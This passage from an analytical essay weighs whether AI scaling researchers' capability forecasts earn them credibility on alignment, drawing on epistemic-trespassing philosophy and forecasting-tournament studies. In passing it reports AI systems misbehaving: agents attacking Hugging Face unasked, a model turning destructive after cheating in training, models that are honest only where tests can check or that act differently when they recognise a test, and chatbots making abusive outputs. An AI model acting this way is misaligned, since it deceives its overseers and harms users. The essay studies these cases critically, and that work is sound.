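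The terms aren't fully independent, because a more capable model may also be harder to stop. If so, a capability forecast is also evidence about the last term, which strengthens the argument somewhat, but it doesn't settle the middle one. A good forecaster of capabilities could have predicted that AI agents would soon be able to carry out something like the Hugging Face attack, but not that OpenAI's agents would do it unasked.

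The argument is stronger when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Some people already want to build biological weapons, so a model's ability to help them is a larger part of the danger. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 a leading model could give terrorists substantial help in building such weapons. Its authors later judged the prediction on track, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their models' risk level for biology. The danger still depends partly on a model's dispositions, since it may refuse to help.

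*AI 2027* also illustrates what capability forecasts leave out. In the scenario, safety researchers at a fictional company can't tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things its testers can check. To find out, they would have to understand what goes on inside the model, and they don't yet know how. *AI 2027* forecasts the company's revenue to the nearest billion dollars but leaves this question open.

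They did make one forecast about bad behavior in public use. They expected that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, unless users had provoked them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. They list this as a possible counterexample but couldn't decide how far it counted, because users had prompted some of the behavior. That makes this forecast harder to score than one about revenue.

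Audits like the ones Jan Leike relies on measure some kinds of misbehavior, though imperfectly. So one reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* went too far in concluding that "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement" because no one can grade it until something goes badly wrong. But forecasters can't build a track record on AI dispositions until they make predictions that somebody can score.

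### What insiders can see

Researchers at AI companies work with models that the public can't use, and they see the results of internal tests, which may be the most natural reason to listen to them. Someone who has watched a new model at work for two months knows things about it that no outsider can infer from a trend.

Recent events give this argument some support. METR based its November estimate on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent inside Anthropic. When the estimate came out, many people moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why they had needed it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going. He thought people should have updated months before. If METR is right, those who dismissed the companies' statements as marketing made a mistake.

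But this is a reason to credit anyone with inside access, whether or not they have worked on scaling laws. Sam McCandlish, who helped lead the 2020 scaling study and is now one of Anthropic's co-founders, responded to METR's report by saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He knows this because he works there, and an Anthropic engineer who has never made a forecast could say it with equal authority. METR's researchers acquired similar authority in less than three months. Aschenbrenner no longer works at OpenAI, so he lacks that authority on its current models, whatever one thinks of his predictions. A scaling researcher's record and his access are separate reasons to give him credit, and the second can expire.

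Outsiders can't check findings that depend on inside access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. McCandlish said that the data were proprietary and could have helped competitors. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's central estimate largely on trust. Critics have also pointed out that METR needs Anthropic's permission to have any access.

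Insiders at different companies don't report the same thing, either. Shortly after METR's report, OpenAI published richer data on how AI was affecting its own research. Mother Jones reports that, on a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Anthropic may be accelerating more, or one of the estimates may be wrong, and we can't tell which just by trusting insiders.

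Inside access is most valuable when researchers describe something they have observed, such as a new model that cheated in a test. It's less useful for predicting what models will do in two years, because insiders haven't seen those models either. Critics also doubt that insiders know much more than outsiders about safety in particular.

### Habits of judgment

The last argument is about character. Most people who doubted scaling relied on intuition, such as the feeling that a program trained to predict text could never reason. The scaling researchers trusted the measurements and said so when it was unpopular. People who prefer data to intuition and can tolerate being in a minority ought to do better than average on other questions too. This is the best reading of Aschenbrenner's praise for those who trusted the trendlines.

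The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the idea is worth testing. After its experts did so badly on the programming question, it wrote that it wanted to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what they believed about other topics.

There is also some evidence that good habits help in forecasting AI progress. Todd worked out why his early forecasts had been too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the kind of curve that AI progress tends to follow, a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like one from 10% to 12%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

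But being right against the consensus is weak evidence of such habits, because stubborn people are sometimes right too. In an invented example, 1,000 people each defy the experts on one technical question. Of these, 100 weigh evidence unusually well and have an 80% chance of being right, while the other 900 are merely contrary and have a 30% chance. On average, 80 careful people and 270 contrary ones will be right, so more than three-quarters of those who are right will have no special judgment. The same problem arises whenever contrary people greatly outnumber careful ones.

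Several independent successes would help to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. But most successful loss forecasts came true for the same reason, that scaling continued, so they aren't very independent. Unlike someone who just had faith in bigger models, Kaplan's team and OpenAI's forecasters measured carefully and committed themselves to numbers.

Preferring data to intuition can also fail. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated how much computing power AI would need to transform the world, and used this to forecast when it would happen. According to a later review by Scott Alexander, quoted in the same LessWrong discussion, she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power their money would buy. But she estimated that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first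 rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of progress at matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By then that was an easy task, and algorithms were improving more slowly on it than at the frontier. She had also said that this was the number she was least sure of. Her forecast shows that someone can be right about computing power and badly wrong about the next quantity in the same calculation. Her data measured something slightly different from what she needed to know, and that problem is much worse for someone who moves from predicting loss to predicting dispositions.

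*AI 2027* has had mixed results when its forecasters chose between their models and their instincts. When they wrote the scenario, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for an AI system that could outdo the best human programmers. He chose 2030, to allow for things the model might have missed. In August 2026 he was glad he had, and he again set his new forecast later than the model's. By November he and his co-authors thought a still more demanding milestone would probably arrive in 2027. He had good reasons each time, but someone using his experience to decide whether to trust data or judgment would have reached a different conclusion in August than in November.

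If a scaling researcher has good habits, those habits should also show when he talks about AI behavior and safety. He will say what he has measured, what would change his mind and which of his earlier predictions about behavior were wrong. Listeners can then examine that evidence directly and rely less on his character.

### Where the extra weight belongs

If all four arguments succeed as far as they can, a scaling forecaster deserves more attention than an equally intelligent commentator without a scaling forecaster's record. That extra attention should go mainly to the forecaster's claims about capabilities.

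In practice this means judging the parts of a claim separately. In their November update, for instance, Lifland and colleagues predict that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also write that companies are not on track to align such systems. The group's graded record is a reason to take the first claim more seriously than a typical panel's median, though its dates have been wrong in both directions. The record is little help in judging the second claim, which depends on how well training has controlled the dispositions of existing models and whether the same methods would work on much more capable ones.

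The same distinction between capability and behavior applies to reassuring forecasts. If a researcher with an excellent record of forecasting capabilities says that next year's models will be too weak to run a cyberattack on their own, his record is a good reason to worry less about that attack. But if he says that they will be able to run one and will never attempt it, his record supports only the claim about their ability.

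## The case against carrying the credit over

Some critics would give a scaling forecaster less credit. Their simplest argument is that the forecasts were accurate because loss changes regularly with scale, so their accuracy is weak evidence of good judgment.

### The curve and the forecaster

Critics can argue that predicting a model's loss is like predicting tides. A tide table gives the time of high water months ahead, usually to within minutes, but nobody concludes that its publisher has unusual judgment, because tides are regular and the method of calculating them is public. Similarly, once Kaplan and his co-authors published their loss curve in 2020, anyone who trusted it could extend it.

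In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the AI industry's forecasts in general. They argue that these forecasts rely on "crude trend extrapolation", which doesn't require deep technical expertise. *AI scaling myths*, another skeptical essay, points out that the laws cover only perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, and that no such law governs the appearance of new abilities. It calls perplexity "more or less irrelevant" to the people who use a model. That's too strong, since performance on many tasks improves as loss falls, but extending the loss curve doesn't by itself predict performance on any of those tasks.

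Some people can extend the curve better than others. One way to distinguish a forecaster's skill from how easy the quantity is to predict is to compare his error with that of a standard method using the same data. The Delphi team's error was about an eighth of the standard formula's, and the team deserves credit for the difference. That difference shows skill at fitting curves to training runs. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for GPT-4.

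A better reply is that the early forecasters had no accepted curve to extend. Someone had to think of measuring loss across a huge range of model sizes, believe the pattern would continue far beyond the data, and spend years and a lot of money on that belief. This took judgment that most of the field didn't show.

It is hard to say how much judgment the success with scaling shows. Amodei remembers that in 2019 he gave scaling about a 50% chance of working. If a doubter at the time gave it 10%, the outcome was five times as probable on Amodei's estimate as on the doubter's. That is decent evidence that Amodei judged scaling better, but it comes from one big question, since the later successes mostly depended on the same trend.

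The reply also applies to only a few people. By the time Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, the curve was more than four years old and GPT-4 had already fit it. A researcher who joined an AI company in 2023 and then correctly forecast the next model's loss was using a known technique well. He didn't make the early bet, and he shouldn't get credit for it just for working with people who did.

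Sometimes a forecast made from public information tells us about the person who made it. In August 2021, when the scaling laws had been public for a year and a half and ChatGPT didn't exist, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Many people could have read the same papers in 2021, but very few wrote anything like it. The interviewer's verdict is an overall impression, so it deserves less weight than a score against fixed rules, but the loss curve alone clearly doesn't explain the essay's success.

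The researchers who discovered the scaling laws have a relevant talent for recognizing a stable pattern where other people see noise or a coincidence. But Kaplan's team found the right pattern in the loss and still gave the wrong advice about model size, even though model size is much more closely related to loss than deception is. If one of these researchers found an equally stable pattern in some disposition, such as how often models deceive their users, that talent would have carried over, and the researcher could show people the pattern.

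This argument also counts against the critics who refused to extend the curve, because if extending it was so easy, they made an easy mistake. They can answer that they never doubted the curve. *AI scaling myths*, for example, accepts that loss falls with striking predictability as models grow, but doubts that new capabilities will keep appearing. It also cites practical obstacles to further growth, including a shortage of high-quality training data and industry pressure to make models smaller. That's a fair answer from anyone who distinguished loss from capabilities at the time. But it means that much of their doubt was about capabilities, which people who followed the trends have so far predicted better than most expert panels.

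### Epistemic trespassing

Even a forecaster with excellent judgment may have shown it in a different field from the one in question. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes "epistemic trespassers", people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. Competence, as he defines it, requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well.

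His main example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested this and found that they didn't. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

The comparison with scaling researchers is closer than it may look, because Pauling's expertise was relevant. Vitamin C is a chemical, and he was one of the best chemists in the world. But someone can know a great deal about a molecule without knowing whether large doses of it cure colds. Researchers have to test that by giving it to people.

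Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is most common, and hardest to notice, on what he calls *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which paleontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. An expert in one of these fields can easily feel comfortable with the whole question while lacking much of what they need to answer it.

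How hard it will be to align a future AI system is this kind of question. Deciding what its developers and users intend, and whose intentions should take priority when they conflict, is partly a matter for ethics and law. Understanding how training changes the system's dispositions requires machine learning. Those dispositions are difficult to measure if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and psychologists and computer security experts have long experience with subjects and attackers who do that. If companies are racing to release such systems, the answer also depends on economics and politics.

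Expertise in machine learning doesn't guarantee familiarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, even if their final goals differ. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

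The survey shows that a person can be an expert on AI without having come across instrumental convergence, one of the best-known arguments about alignment. It doesn't show that learning about the argument makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. It also doesn't show that the argument's prediction is correct. Amodei knows the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power, and he rejects it.

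The charge of trespassing therefore fits scaling researchers only partly. Machine learning is one of the fields the question requires, so a scaling researcher who explains how reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior is within his own field. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a forum post about Ballantyne's paper, makes a similar point about moving electricity grids to renewable energy. An expert in just one of the relevant fields is better qualified than a layperson, but still trespasses if he answers the whole question alone.

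By this standard, most of the critics are trespassing too. A philosopher who has never trained a model lacks evidence and skills the question requires, and so does an economist who is sure AI will remain an ordinary technology. Someone who dismisses scaling researchers on these grounds can't rely on a confident philosopher instead.

#### When a trespasser can stay confident

Ballantyne says that an expert who realizes he is trespassing has a reason to become less confident, unless he has a good defense. The expert might argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is sometimes true, and Ballantyne himself ignores astrologers, but a person usually has to know a field quite well to tell that it's worthless. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence isn't qualified to dismiss it.

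An expert might instead claim that evidence from his own field settles the question. Ballantyne doubts that experts often have such evidence, because it would normally have ended the argument. Well-informed people still disagree about how hard alignment is, so anyone who thinks he has proof should wonder why those people haven't accepted it.

The most important defense for scaling researchers is that skill in one field transfers to another. To show when this works, Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Researchers had told some of the boys how light bends between air and water, which makes the target appear out of place. When the researchers changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Their knowledge transferred because the same principle applied at both depths. Ballantyne adds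 that if the boys had known only that the next target would be in a different liquid, they would have had much less reason to expect success.

Ballantyne also considers an expert who argues that his good record in his own field shows he would have one in another. The argument for trusting scaling researchers about alignment is very similar. Ballantyne replies that in experiments even small changes of subject or setting can stop a skill from transferring. If a classical pianist says he can play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it, we should ask him to play some. Likewise, a scaling researcher who claims to foresee how models will behave should be able to point to predictions about their behavior.

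Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question in another field from holding a confident opinion about it. He suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, and he advises experts to do it with help, by asking colleagues from the other fields to test their answers. An expert can also make a conditional claim and leave the condition to somebody else. For example, a machine learning researcher might say that if security specialists can keep a model from detecting its tests, then a certain kind of training will make it more honest. The researcher would need to defend only the part about training.

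#### People who can't check

Ballantyne is mostly concerned with what trespassers should believe once they notice they are trespassing, but many never notice. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, wanted an explanation that also covers them, and based it on the relationship between experts and their audience. He argues that trespassing is wrong because it is "an abuse of expert authority that neglects novice vulnerabilities".

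On this account, it matters a great deal whether listeners can test a researcher's authority, even if he is equally confident and equally mistaken either way. If a scaling researcher tells alignment researchers that deception will be easy to train away, they can ask for his evidence and tell him what he has missed. If he says it on television, most viewers can only decide whether to trust him, and his reputation may be all they have to go on.

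Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, cites the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's practical guideline that an expert speaking outside his field should tell people he isn't speaking as an expert when they may reasonably think he is. Amodei partly does this when he writes that nothing in his essay is meant to communicate certainty. But he doesn't say there which of his concerns fall outside his field, and readers deciding how far to trust him need that information more than a general warning.

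DiPaolo's account also explains why it matters that a speaker gives his reasons. Most readers of Amodei's essay can't repeat the experiments it describes, but other researchers can examine and criticize them. If a researcher says only that he has been right before, everyone else can examine only his record.

#### Who owns the question

Some philosophers think Ballantyne makes crossing between fields look more suspicious than it is. Fields overlap, and experts in neighboring ones work together all the time. In a hospital, for instance, a blood specialist in charge of a patient may reject a cancer specialist's advice to do a bone marrow transplant because she knows the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to support one. Without claiming to be a cancer specialist, she knows enough about the treatment, and more about this patient, to see why it won't work.

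If authority extends as far as two fields overlap, a researcher who studies scaling has some authority on alignment. It is strongest on questions such as whether a training method will still work on a much larger model. The researcher has less authority on whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well when nobody is watching, and little or none on whether governments will agree to slow AI development, though all three questions can come up in one interview.

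Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but they don't think this is enough. A justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the state of the debate very seriously. A listener can check for this fairly easily by noticing whether a researcher describes the best opposing arguments accurately or talks as though nobody had thought about the subject before.

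Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who decides the boundaries of expertise. Experts usually certify each other, and he argues that some groups have held authority over a subject without having the expertise they claimed, which he calls epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists, who in his view repeatedly and falsely promised that their theory would be testable, and a school of macroeconomists who cited one another's work and gave bad advice during the financial crisis. In chemistry, by contrast, it's fairly easy to tell an expert from a crank, because the expert can make useful things happen and explain to others how to repeat them.

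This objection is strong in a field as young as AI alignment. Researchers can show that a technique makes today's models lie less, which is something like the chemist's demonstration, but nobody can yet do the same for systems much smarter than people. Alignment specialists who are sure that such systems will be dangerous, or sure that they will be manageable, can't claim the final say just because they have studied the question longest.

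Smith also thinks that Ballantyne overlooks the benefits of outsiders. He quotes business researchers who asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. That's a good reason to let scaling researchers propose ideas about alignment. But a novel idea can be wrong, and the carpenters' suggestions were useful only if somebody could try them out. The result isn't evidence that anyone should have believed the carpenters because they were good at carpentry.

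Another of Smith's examples is Nate Silver, a baseball statistician who moved into political forecasting. Silver began as an outsider and earned credit by publishing election forecasts that people could compare with the results. Smith's argument defeats the rule that only recognized alignment experts may speak. But it doesn't give scaling researchers any credit in advance, because it implies that no group, including theirs, has special authority on the question.

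### What insiders stand to gain

Ballantyne mentions in passing that makers of vitamin C tablets paid for Pauling's campaign against conventional medicine and earned fortunes from supplements. Many critics of the AI industry would consider such financial interests the most important part of the story. The best-known scaling researchers run AI companies or have worked for them, and what they say about their products can be worth billions of dollars.

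Narayanan and colleagues make this case in "Let's stop deferring to insiders", a section of their essay. They were writing just after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all had trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had promised for years that larger models would keep getting better, but many were now saying that progress would come from inference scaling, which means letting a model do more computation on each task. Narayanan and colleagues were bothered by how quickly the leaders had changed their story, though they thought it was premature to conclude that making models larger had stopped working.

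They find the reasons for trusting insiders weak. Insiders see unreleased models, but so many companies are close to the frontier that this puts them ahead by a few months at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Academia has as much technical expertise as industry does. The future of a technology also depends on business and society. Industry leaders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade, and how fast those cars arrived depended partly on whether the public would tolerate experiments on its roads. They also see an obvious reason to distrust insiders, who profit when people believe them.

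The essay's main example is Ilya Sutskever, whom it describes as probably the most notable proponent of scaling. When he was at OpenAI, the company needed to raise money, so he had an incentive to talk up scaling. He then started Safe Superintelligence, which had far less money than its rivals and had to convince investors that it could compete anyway. In late 2024 he said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now "back in the age of wonder and discovery". The essay suggests that he may have changed his view because his situation had changed.

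Sutskever's financial interests may explain why he changed his mind, but the evidence had changed too. When he spoke, several companies were reportedly struggling with larger models, and an honest researcher with no money at stake might have changed his mind for that reason. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case in which only the researcher's interests or only the evidence changed. Here both changed at around the same time, so the example shows that he had a motive but not that it influenced him.

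The essay's doubts about insiders' capability forecasts have held up poorly. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and most AI experts underestimated progress. The essay's claim about safety needs separate evidence, because the new models and public tests that were used to check the leaders' capability forecasts can't show whether people inside the companies know more about alignment than outsiders do.

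Narayanan and colleagues say that outsiders overestimate what insiders at AI companies know, especially about safety. Insiders had long hinted that people would be worried if they knew what the companies knew. When whistleblowers came forward, most turned out to be relying on the same kind of speculation as everyone else. A footnote limits this claim to knowledge about the safety of the models themselves, because the whistleblowers did reveal new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

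Whistleblowers are a small and unusual sample, and the people with the most important information may not have spoken. The claim also looks too strong now. Outsiders couldn't have been the first to see Claude turn destructive after cheating, because it happened in Anthropic's own training environments, but they could judge the result for themselves once Anthropic had published it. The essay's warning applies best to an insider who asks people to be reassured or frightened by evidence he won't describe.

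An AI company can have commercial reasons both to reassure people about its models and to warn about them. It gains if customers and lawmakers think its models are safe, but when it describes them as dangerous, it also tells investors that they are extremely powerful. Strict regulation may suit a rich company if smaller rivals can't afford to comply, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. Warnings can also hurt the company's business, since if it persuades the world to slow down, it will have to delay its own products.

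A cynic can therefore find a selfish motive for almost anything the head of an AI company says, reading calm as an attempt to avoid regulation and alarm as advertising. Because this suspicion fits both messages equally well, it gives us a reason to rely less on his word but doesn't show which message is false. It sometimes helps to check when a concern began. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. If so, Anthropic's interests can't have caused his original concern, though they may still affect which solutions he prefers.

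Most people can't reliably compare experts' motives either. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of someone who trusts one expert over another because the second has financial interests in the subject. To do this well, he would have to know that the first expert's interests were less of a problem, which a novice usually doesn't know. A university professor who criticizes AI companies may have a grant, a book or a consulting business that depends on the criticism.

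Critics also have reputations to protect. Gary Marcus, one of the most prominent skeptics of scaling, reports in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct "by my count". He published the whole list, so readers can grade it themselves. They may well reach a different total, because some of his conclusions, such as that AI agents hadn't turned out to be reliable, depend on how reliable an agent has to be. Someone who has spent years predicting that AI would disappoint has a reason to set that standard high. People who have long predicted catastrophe have a similar incentive to see every incident as the beginning of one.

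A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, but it can hurt one interest and serve another. Jan Leike slightly damaged his reputation as a forecaster when he admitted that his worried memo about misbehaving models hadn't aged well. The same admission was good news for Anthropic, which employs him and sells the models.

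## Whether forecasting skill carries over to other questions

People who trust a scaling researcher about alignment because he forecast loss accurately are assuming that those who predict one thing well tend to predict other things well. Ballantyne doubts that skills carry over so easily. Psychologists have tested the assumption by scoring hundreds of people's forecasts of many different events, although most of the events were political or economic.

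### Experts outside their specialty

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known of these studies in 2005 as a book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reported that the experts came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and that he asked them about subjects both inside and outside their specialties. A typical question had three possible outcomes. In an example from Collins's summary of the book, an expert might have to divide ten points between economic growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

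Specialists forecasting in their own field did about as well as professionals from other fields. Both groups beat undergraduates, so some general knowledge helped. But LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that more specialized knowledge soon stopped adding accuracy. The average forecaster barely beat random guessing, and the better statistical models easily beat even the best group of experts. Still, some people were consistently more accurate than others, and those who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own.

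This consistency is good evidence that forecasting skill in one area deserves some credit in another. The study also weakens the objection that scaling researchers are speaking outside their field, since people who forecast outside their own field did no worse than the specialists. But it also weakens a scaling researcher's claim to be trusted because he knows AI so well, since specialist knowledge gave Tetlock's experts almost no advantage. The topics in the study were also fairly similar. Someone who has learned why governments lose elections in one country can apply much of that to another. It's a bigger step from knowing how loss falls with computing power to knowing when a model will lie.

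Tetlock traced differences in forecasters' accuracy mainly to how they thought. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called people hedgehogs if they explained as much as possible with one big idea, and foxes if they drew on many ideas and criticized their own. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly at long-term forecasts about their own specialty. When a forecast turned out wrong, hedgehogs changed their minds only 19% as much as the rules of probability required, compared with 59% for foxes.

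Scaling is one big idea that has worked very well on the questions it covers. A researcher who expects it to settle alignment too is thinking like a hedgehog, as is a critic who expects every new model to disappoint or a pessimist who is sure that training always leads to power-seeking. Amodei's essay on the risks of AI is more foxlike, because he distrusts neat stories about AI behavior, whether hopeful or grim.

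### The same forecasters over two years

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of the participants, who could answer up to 199 questions over two years. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first months of 2012 and whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt.

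The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and what happened, then adds the squares, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. On a question with two outcomes, someone who gave 75% to the one that occurred would score 0.125. The participants averaged 0.30, while someone who gave every outcome the same probability would have averaged 0.53.

To test whether accuracy lasted, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed slightly more than half a standard deviation apart on average. The gap would have disappeared if the early leaders had just been lucky. People who were accurate about one region also tended to be accurate about others, and people who did well on short questions tended to do well on long ones.

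Some people are better forecasters than others, and their skill carries over from Greek debt to North Korean weapons. The study can't show whether it would carry over to a subject unlike politics or economics. Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy. Intelligence might still help a forecaster who moved to a new subject, but knowledge of politics might not.

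A forecaster who changes subjects might also lose the benefit of practice. In a forecasting tournament, scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. One explanation is that practice partly made up for differences in ability. If scaling researchers are similar, one who turns to alignment will keep some of his forecasting skill but will have to learn the rest by studying alignment.

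### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing the inference that listeners make about AI. According to the institute, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022 to make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to persuade one another. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

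Argument hadn't settled the matter, so the institute hoped to learn whom to believe from the accuracy of their forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the institute's results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts working on their own subjects were about equally accurate overall.

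But the two groups made different mistakes. On four measures of AI progress, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the experts were further off. It cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The superforecasters were therefore too optimistic about hydrogen, although they had been too cautious about AI. They also did better than the experts on hydrogen but not on AI, so their advantage on one question did not carry over to the other.

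The tournament's most important result is that participants' accuracy on the settled questions had little relation to their views on long-term risk. When the institute compared accuracy with estimates of various risks by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't help show whether people should be reassured or alarmed.

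The tournament is weak evidence that accuracy and views on risk are unconnected. With at most 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to tell from chance. The accuracy scores were also rough, because they came from only 38 questions on mixed subjects, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A slight connection could still exist, but the tournament doesn't indicate its direction.

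A more serious limit is that all three studies score only questions that resolve within a few years. Mellers and her co-authors used questions that stayed open for an average of 109 days and at most 418. They write that Tetlock's earlier forecasts reached up to five years ahead. The questions scored so far from the 2022 tournament all resolved within about three years, and the next group is due to resolve in 2030.

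Most claims about how hard alignment will be have no set date when they can be scored. If a researcher says that people will be able to control AI systems much smarter than themselves, nobody can score the claim until such systems exist. Even then, people may disagree about whether a system that behaves well is aligned or is behaving well only until it has a better opportunity to pursue other goals.

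Some of the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study complained that his questions covered too short a period. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they argued that irreversible trends were at work even if particular events were hard to predict. They could have been right, and someone confident about the long-term future of AI might make the same argument. But anyone who makes it can't claim a track record, because nobody has scored forecasts over that long a period.

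### Being skilled at part of a job

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of experienced professionals, expected to disagree about expertise but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they describe *fractionated expertise*, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks of the job but not at others, and they think it is normal. For example, an auditor may be an expert on figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A researcher could likewise be excellent at forecasting loss but poor at judging whether a model will deceive its users.

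In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that people develop skilled intuition where events follow regular patterns and they can learn those patterns through practice and quick, clear feedback. Researchers who forecast loss have both advantages, since every training run ends with a number to compare with the forecast. Researchers who test existing models also get some feedback about those models' dispositions, but nobody has had such feedback about systems much smarter than people.

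Kahneman and Klein note that professionals often get good feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They warn that success with the short-term judgments can make people overconfident about the long-term ones. They were writing about intuition, and researchers forecast loss by calculation, so the warning applies better to interviews, in which a researcher may have to say on the spot how future systems will behave, than to those forecasts.

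Confidence is a poor guide to where a researcher's expertise ends. A better sign is whether they ever decline to answer a question. Klein found that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and face consequences for their mistakes, usually resist giving opinions outside their competence.

### One success or five

One correct bold prediction is weak evidence of skill, because lucky forecasters can outnumber skilled ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 forecasters are skilled and get a bold prediction right 80% of the time, while the others get it right 30% of the time. On average, 160 skilled and 240 unskilled forecasters will get their first prediction right, so a forecaster who does has a 40% chance of being skilled.

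Two independent correct calls raise the chance that a forecaster is skilled to 64%. After five, about 66 skilled forecasters and 2 unskilled ones will have been right every time, so the chance is 97%. For scaling researchers, the chance could be about 40% or about 97%, depending on how many independent correct calls they have made.

Scaling researchers' many successful loss forecasts aren't independent evidence of skill, because anyone who had backed scaling, for good reasons or bad, would have expected each of them. Suppose that once scaling has worked for one model, a skilled forecaster has a 95% chance of being right about the next and an unskilled one has a 90% chance. If we put the chance that a forecaster is skilled at 40% after the first success, four more successes raise it to only 45%.

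The early supporters of scaling probably deserve credit for more than one correct prediction but less than two. They expected loss to keep falling and models to become far more capable as it did. The second prediction could have failed even if the first had succeeded, so it deserves some extra credit. But the two were closely connected, so 64% is too generous. Precise forecasts such as OpenAI's for GPT-4 show additional skill at fitting curves but don't show additional skill at making bold predictions.

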